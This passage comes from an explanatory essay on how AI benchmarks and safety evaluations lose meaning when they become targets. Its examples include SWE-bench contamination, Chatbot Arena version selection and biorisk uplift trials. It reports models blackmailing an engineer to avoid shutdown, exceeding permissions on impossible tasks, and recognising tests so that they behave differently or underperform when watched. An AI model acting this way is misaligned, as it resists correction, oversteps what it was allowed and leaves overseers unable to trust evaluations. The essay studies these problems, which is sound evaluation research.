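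Another approach is to keep replacing the questions, as LiveBench does to limit contamination. Its index was still 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500. The best models were level with each other, but their scores of about 79% were well short of full marks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and their index can't distinguish it from saturation at the ceiling. Replacing the questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a test will separate models of similar ability.

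A test can also adapt to whoever is taking it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrowed a method from computerised school examinations. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate two properties of each question: its difficulty b, and its discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model of ability θ then answers correctly with this probability:

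p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far and picks the question that will add the most information. If the questions all separate stronger models from weaker ones equally well, this is the one the model has about a 50% chance of getting right. A model that answers the first questions correctly therefore gets harder ones.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models at many points during their training. A useful test should show a model improving as its training continues. With ten questions per benchmark, the correlation between training progress and measured ability was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with the same number of questions. The adaptive scores also better predicted how models would rank on a different test of the same ability.

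That is good evidence that adaptive tests waste fewer questions and take longer to saturate. But the program can only choose from the questions it has, so it can't separate two models that answer all the hardest ones. It also doesn't help if the answers have leaked. Someone still has to write new questions and check the marking.

### SWE-bench Verified

Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. Each task comes from a bug report or request in an open-source project. The model is given the report and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it, and writes a fix. A program then runs hidden tests on the fix, and the model passes only if the fix passes all of them.

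OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software developers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set and removed the faulty ones. The benchmark worked well at first, but by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the flaws found in an audit of 138 problems.

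The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited problems. One test required the fix to include a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The tests were too broad in another 18.8%. One problem description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

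The flawed problems total about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them legitimately, legitimate scores could reach at most 84%. The best score of 80.9% was already close to that, which could explain much of the slowdown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It had previously estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors.

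OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, along with the version of the software that had probably introduced it, which suggests that the model had learned it from its training data.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem for up to 15 turns. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its solution, including the exact line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another solution word for word. A separate check confirmed that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

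This is strong evidence that the answers had leaked, but it doesn't show how much the leaks raised scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 nearly impossible problems from memory, they added about six percentage points to its score. Memory may have helped with other problems too. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming. That conclusion is reasonable for the last few points, but the evidence doesn't show that the earlier gains were illusory, and OpenAI says the benchmark had been a strong signal of progress.

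The tests could also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The programmers would not have accepted many of these fixes into their projects. The benchmark therefore had marking errors in both directions, and the total score doesn't show how far they cancel out.

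A model's score also depends on the software that lets it read files and run commands. When Epoch AI upgraded this software and let models process more text, scores improved significantly. Epoch AI also blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so a model can't look up the human programmer's fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but less than five months later it audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in the old benchmark, but faulty marking was still a problem.

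### Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions and vote between two replies, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Because visitors write the questions, there are no answers to leak, but developers optimised for the ratings in other ways.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4 that April. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of ten points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, enough to suggest that the model would win 53% of votes against an equally good rival. This error is regressional Goodhart, and rating the chosen version on a fresh set of votes would remove it.

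Even with fresh votes, a developer can raise a model's rating by fitting it to the voters' tastes. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. But Meta had earned this rating with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and it released a different version to the public. When the site's operators tested the public version, it came 32nd, a difference far too large to be luck.

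The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters, and they tightened their rules. But they disputed some of the figures in Singh and colleagues' paper and replied that any developer could submit several versions, so it was not unfair if one chose to submit more than another.

This reply answers a complaint about unequal treatment, but it doesn't explain what the ratings mean. Even if every developer could test 27 versions, those that did would gain an advantage over those that tested one. The experimental Maverick was also good at producing responses that visitors liked, so its rating was a fair measure of how much people enjoyed them. The rating was misleading as a measure of how accurate and useful the responses were, or of the model that people could download.

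### FrontierMath and problems without answers

Mathematics is the clearest case of high scores that came with real ability. In late 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians with answers that a program could check. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted only 32% by the end of the year.

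The 94% score alone was not enough to show that the models had learned to do mathematics. The problems were secret, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The benchmark also checked only the final answer, so a model could earn full marks with a good guess or a faulty argument.

Problems that nobody has solved avoid both difficulties, because there is no answer to leak and a solution must include a proof. During 2026, AI systems began to solve such problems in large numbers. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis,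 arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Success on a few well-chosen problems might reflect a narrow skill. As late as August, AI's greatest mathematical successes had been on problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians trying to work out what made those problems unusual. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a much wider range of work, the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, which cover most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI's model had fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

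Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which weakens another suspicion, that AI is mainly good at searching for a single example that disproves a general claim. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems. For human results over the past decade, the share was a quarter.

OpenAI had selected these results from about 4,000 problems it gave the model, far more attempts than Meta's 27 versions. Picking the highest of many ratings favours lucky ones, but the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

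The selection does affect the success rate. Leech and colleagues calculate 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced 45%. Both rates depend on which problems someone chose to include, so neither is a fixed measure of the model's ability. The solved problems are better evidence of what the model can do, and the full list of attempts is better evidence of how reliably.

Checking the proofs still takes some care. OpenAI withdrew three of the results and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For those, a person only has to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem.

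These results show that the gains on FrontierMath transferred to problems outside it, because the benchmark contained none of the open problems and nobody could have trained a model on their solutions. Developers were certainly trying to make their models better at mathematics, and in this case their efforts raised mathematical ability as well as benchmark scores. The results provide less evidence about whether the same models also improved at tasks unlike mathematics.

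### Evidence that separates the cases

In all three cases, scores rose quickly and the best systems were soon close together. A leaderboard would look much the same for each, and the useful evidence came from outside the scores.

| What someone might suspect | How to check | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Ask models for details they could know only from the solution | Three models recalled solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems |
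| Faulty marking | Have experts review both failures and passes | SWE-bench Verified rejected good fixes and accepted poor ones |
| A lucky version | Count the versions tested and collect new votes on the winner | Meta had tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena |
| A specially tuned version | Test the version that the public can use | Llama 4 Maverick fell from second to 32nd |
| No real ability behind the score | Set new problems and check the solutions independently | AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians |

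Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would make some of this evidence routine. Organisers would have to publish audit results, any hidden requirements in their tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. The second score would be especially helpful for SWE-bench Verified, where nobody knows how much of the total score depends on bad problems. It would need careful interpretation, though, because the cleaner problems might also be easier. Auditing the benchmark also can't replace a test of transfer.

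Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a proof is much easier to check than to find. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied Akhtar and colleagues' index to different kinds of task. The best scores on saturated mathematics benchmarks were all nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the best scores were also close together, but well below full marks. Majumdar attributes this to a limit on each task, set by how far the question determines the right answer. A complete mathematical problem determines it fully, while a request for a story leaves much to the reader's taste.

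If that is right, a better model may never get close to full marks for writing, and a low plateau there doesn't show that models have stopped improving. The scores alone can't confirm the explanation, because inconsistent marking would produce the same plateau. Researchers could check for inconsistency by having the same readers mark the same stories twice. If the readers often disagreed with their earlier marks, the marking would explain at least part of the limit.

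## Safety evaluations as targets, 2024 to 2026

AI developers use test scores to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A misleading score can do more harm here than on a coding benchmark, where a customer who trusts it may buy the wrong model.

Safety evaluations rely on two kinds of test. A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so a low score is reassuring. A *behaviour test* measures whether a model acts well when it could act badly, for example by refusing to write a fraudulent email, so a high score is reassuring.

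### How scores support a release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets capability thresholds. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold:

1. Testers evaluate several versions of the model saved during training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.
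2. They count the highest score that any version achieves.
3. Specialist teams report on the results, and a separate internal team criticises the report.
4. The officer responsible for the policy and the chief executive make the decision.

Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability, as it did when Meta tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. In safety evaluations of dangerous abilities, this error is the safer one, because it leads developers to take more precautions than they need to.

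Direct optimisation also affects these tests differently, because a low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Better prompts and tools therefore make the result more informative. On one test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with Anthropic's standard set-up, so testers who used only the standard set-up would have underestimated the model. A developer that wants to release its model has little commercial reason to look for such improvements.

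The same system card reports many behaviour tests, including some that give the model harmful requests it should refuse and others that simulate a chance to deceive or sabotage. The developer wants a high score on these tests, as it would on a coding benchmark, and can train the model to get one.

| | Dangerous-capability test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring score | Low | High |
| How that score can mislead | Testers used weak prompts or tools, or the model held back | Developers trained the model on similar cases, or the model noticed the test |
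| What saturation at the ceiling means | The test can no longer rule out the danger | The model behaves well, or has only learned to behave well on this test |

### When a model can do everything on the test

Opus 4.6 solved almost all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when allowed 30 attempts at each task. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its cybersecurity tests to track the progress of its models.

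The tests of AI research had a similar problem. A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic could easily rule this out if a model scored below set levels on shorter tasks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

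These employees knew the job well, but they were judging their own employer's product, and outsiders can't repeat the survey as they could rerun a benchmark. Anthropic admitted that such assessments were difficult and subjective. To avoid depending on them, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard its policy sets for models that have crossed the threshold.

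By September 2026, Anthropic no longer claimed that its best model had none of the dangerous abilities listed in its policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. The company judged that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released the version with stronger safeguards to the public and limited direct access to the other to vetted users. The case for public release therefore depended on the safeguards. Dangerous-capability tests still supported a narrower claim, which Anthropic made with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

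One manipulation test measured how well a model could run a campaign to influence people. The version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons for caution, but the second would apply equally to a low score, so a low score could not have provided much reassurance either.

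A dangerous-capability test can also stop providing reassurance long before AI systems reach full marks. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, AI systems mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice tests of biological risk in early 2023, but soon passed them and approached full marks. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. Anthropic reported that Claude's score on this test rose from below the experts' score to comfortably above it within a year.

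The test still isn't saturated. On its text-only questions, the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored 52% in November, tying for third place among 13 models. Experts scored 21.1%. If the worry is that a chatbot might give a novice an expert's advice, models became a concern when they reached about 21%, well below a perfect score.

### Written tests and a real laboratory

A model that answers virology questions better than an expert won't necessarily help a novice in a laboratory. Two experiments, one using written problems and the other practical work, tested how much models from mid-2025 helped novices.

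In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had no scientific or technical background and alternated between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer tasks, and each was assigned to use either language models or only the internet.

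Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without language models to a little over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The widely quoted claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate is based on a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

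Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical skills directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

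| Test | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Written: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Written: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't show that the models made no difference.

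The other results suggest the models helped a little. People with models did better at growing cells, although chance could explain the difference when all participants are counted. They also generally got further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

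The written tests therefore appear to have overstated how much practical help the models gave. One reason is that experts wrote the questions, using technical terms a novice might not know to use. A novice may also fail to notice a wrong answer, and models often gave wrong advice on one of the core tasks. Much laboratory work also depends on handling and seeing things. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

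People also got less from the models than they could have. In Zhang and colleagues' written tests, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, however, participants who used models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

This gap between written tests and hands-on skill is a problem of construct validity, but there is little sign of Goodhart's law. Developers gain little from showing that their models can help make pathogens, and the written tests would have left out hands-on skill even if nobody had tried to raise a score. The gap also makes models look more dangerous than they are, which is the safer kind of error.

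The trial is much less reassuring about newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, because models, tools and people's skill in using them are all improving. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Written tests take far less time, which is one reason developers keep using them.

### When a model never misbehaves on the test

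Models also score near the maximum on some behaviour tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, describes a test of harmful requests as saturated because Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 99.78% of them. A model could score 100% by refusing everything, so Anthropic also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of these, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second test would detect a model that refuses everything, but a model may still have learned to recognise only the kinds of harmful request that developers usually test.

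Anthropic wrote harder requests to evaluate Opus 4.6 because the older measures were nearing saturation. Harder requests make it easier to tell models apart, as harder questions do on capability benchmarks, but they don't necessarily cover the situations that will arise after release.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, first published in January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that few look for unexpected problems. Most of the benchmarks (170, or 81%) test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, such as biased answers to a standard set of questions. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

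A perfect score on most of these benchmarks therefore shows only that the model avoided the failures their designers thought of. About two-thirds also test only a single exchange, so they can't reveal problems that develop over a long conversation.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) mainly or only report how often a model passes or fails. Such scoring counts a mildly rude answer and instructions for a serious crime as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they set the boundaries between levels.

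A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They took its refusal rates from one benchmark and estimated how common each type of request was from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Multiplying the share of requests that the model didn't refuse by how common they are gives a rough estimate of how often it would answer one:

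estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The model refused 97.8% of the self-harm test requests and answered 2.2%. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries. Multiplying 2.2% by 0.05% gives 11 answered self-harm requests per million queries.

| Type of request | Not refused in the test | Share of real queries | Answered per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
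| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last column of the published table wrongly gives about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. These values don't match the other figures and put the two categories in the wrong order. Multiplying the other figures correctly shows that the model answers nearly six times as many sexual requests as violent ones, even though it refuses a larger share of the sexual ones.

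The corrected figures support the main point even more clearly, because the refusal rates all lie between 81% and 98% while the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. These frequencies are still rough estimates, since real requests may be milder or more cleverly worded than those in the test. They also don't measure severity, and eleven harmful answers to people at risk of suicide could matter more than thousands of sexual stories.

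The potential harm from a model also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with imaginary teenagers about suicide attempts. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was more than ten times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator deciding where to act first would want both the failure rate and the harm estimate, though the lower estimate doesn't make Anthropic's model safer for any particular teenager.

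### Safety scores that rise with ability

A model's safety score can also rise simply because the model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warned that developers could then present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. They proposed a way to check for this:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including WinoGrande, the successor to the Winograd schemas.
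2. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a single capability score for each model.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. This measure, the Spearman correlation, is 100% when the rankings are identical and around zero when they are unrelated.

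Ren and colleagues calculated how strongly general capabilities correlated with scores on two benchmarks that researchers had used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers in short conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. They counted anything below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so these two supposed measures of safety behaved much like additional capability benchmarks.

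This is good evidence that a higher score on either benchmark shouldn't count as a separate gain in safety. Both benchmarks reward answers that people like, and people like competent answers, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, and the correlations would probably be lower among models of similar ability.

A safety gain can be real even if scores on the benchmark correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer. Ren and colleagues complained that such gains would have happened anyway, so they don't show that safety research is working. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate poorly with capability.

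In their 2026 survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban concluded that the relationship between capability and safety remains poorly understood, partly because developers test their models in different ways. They recommend reporting capability and safe behaviour separately instead of combining them into one score.

The September system card shows that scores on newer behaviour tests don't always improve with ability. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On a broad automated audit of misbehaviour, it did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5. One model can't establish a general pattern, but these tests evidently measure something besides ability.

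### Training on cases like the test

The most direct evidence that developers can fit a model to a safety test comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this behaviour and checked whether the improvement carried over to other situations.

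The researchers suspected that a gap in training caused the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 had learned good behaviour mostly from ordinary chats, while the test gave it tools and let it act on its own. They trained the model further and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model's original training data predated the test's publication, so it could not have learned the scenarios from that data.

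The researchers first used Claude to write thousands of scenarios similar to the test, each with an unethical way for the model to achieve its goal, and trained Sonnet 4 on responses that didn't take it. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they trained it on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1%.

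They also tried training the model on conversations quite unlike the test. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the test |
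|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good choices and reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios like the test, with good choices and reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same score but behaved differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, and training on scenarios like the test did not improve its results. The model trained to give advice had the best overall result, although it was trained on less than a twentieth as much text as the model with the largest set of test-like scenarios.

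Success on the test-like scenarios didn't transfer, which suggests that the model had been fitted to the test. Koretz and colleagues found the same kind of evidence when they gave pupils a second mathematics test. Kutasov and colleagues add that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A developer that looked only at the original test would think both models equally safe.

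The pattern also appeared in a model that Anthropic released, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

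Training on the advice worked only when the advice was of high quality, so its subject alone does not explain its success. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Other broad training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, none of them written to resemble the test. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of these. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first read different documents about how they should behave. Knowing which examples were used in alignment training is therefore not enough to predict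 what a model will learn from them.

These experiments also count against a simple application of Goodhart's law to safety tests. Anthropic was trying to lower the misbehaviour rate throughout, and some of its methods also improved behaviour in situations very different from the test. The results depended on what the training taught and whether researchers checked behaviour on a different test.

The evidence is limited because Anthropic designed both the training and the audit, which could share blind spots, and because most of the experiments used models that it has since replaced. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee safety, and later work supports their caution. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), tested newer models from Anthropic and other developers in new simulated situations and found that some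 still acted against their instructions. They were searching for failures, so their results show that such failures still occur but not how common they are in ordinary use.

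## Models that recognise a test, and evidence beyond scores

Children tend to behave better when a school inspector is in the room, so she can get the wrong idea of an ordinary day even if no teacher has coached them. AI evaluators face a similar problem with *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used in earnest.

In earlier cases, people who wanted a good score distorted the results. Hutchens designed HeX to win a prize, and Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its blackmail test. Evaluation awareness is a second source of distortion. Even if a developer writes an entirely new test and trains on nothing like it, the result can still be misleading because the model recognises the test and acts differently.

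The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On a dangerous-capability test, it may deliberately underperform or cheat by exploiting what it knows about tests. Some of this could happen without the model planning it. If training has rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, a model may simply have learned to behave well in those situations.

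### Telling tests from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of models' ability to recognise a test. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and had nine leading models classify each as coming from a test or from real use. They asked every model the same five questions about a transcript, and chose those questions because they had worked well on GPT-4.1.

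They reported the results as an AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing produces 0.5 and perfect separation produces 1. The highest result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

This puts the model in the position of a Turing test judge, who reads a conversation and decides who was on the other side. Li and colleagues, of LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, used a question about whether the conversation had an "informal tone". The Finnish judges had relied on much the same clue to identify people, and they were usually wrong.

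Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 models, most of them newer, and 746 transcripts. They found that using a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best questions for each model. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best.

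These scores partly reflect things other than awareness. When six models judged transcripts of each other's real work, which model had done the work explained 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, apparently because of its style. The test transcripts also included many short quiz questions, while the real ones included more coding sessions. A model could separate some of these by subject, which wouldn't help it recognise a realistic simulation of an office. But Needham and colleagues got their highest result on tool-using transcripts, which are closer to the tests evaluators use to look for sabotage.

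### From recognising a test to acting on it

In all these experiments, the researchers asked the model whether it was looking at a test. A model that answers correctly may never consider the question unless asked. To find out whether it considers the question unprompted, evaluators read the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

Li and colleagues cite two examples. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests of scheming. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

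Newer models show the same behaviour. Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra in that model's November 2026 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The percentages for different models come from different tests, so they don't form a trend.

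A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but Li and colleagues note that they don't obviously behave as if unaware of being tested. Counting mentions therefore gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests.

How often a model mentions being tested can still affect an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That was a sensible decision, but it gives developers a reason to want fewer such remarks. If they trained a model not to mention tests, the number of remarks would fall, but the model might recognise tests as well as before.

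A model could recognise a test and still behave as usual, so none of this shows that recognition changes behaviour. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is not enough, because the scenarios may differ in other ways. Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the test the same and alter the model's internal state. Li and colleagues cite several, including some by Anthropic, in which researchers strengthened or removed the internal signals associated with test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Awareness therefore seems to affect behaviour in at least some models. However, such interventions may disturb other things, and they don't show how much awareness has distorted any particular published score.

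This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. After a hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned restraint in general, or only in situations like this one, or it may have recognised the test. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. The fall from 48% to zero is evidence of a real change between the two models, but we can't tell from the score alone what changed.

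### A witness who knows about the test

A machine in a Turing test can be told that it is being tested, as Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 in its prompt. This didn't undermine the test, because the human witness knew too, and the test was meant to measure how well the machine could imitate a person when it tried. Evaluators also want a model's best effort in a dangerous-capability test, but in a behaviour test they want to know what the model does when it isn't trying to pass.

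Even with information about the test and its goal, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games without a persona prompt. A model can therefore recognise a test without having a strategy for passing it. GPT-4.5 could already write short, casual messages, but Jones and Bergen had to work out that these would convince interrogators.

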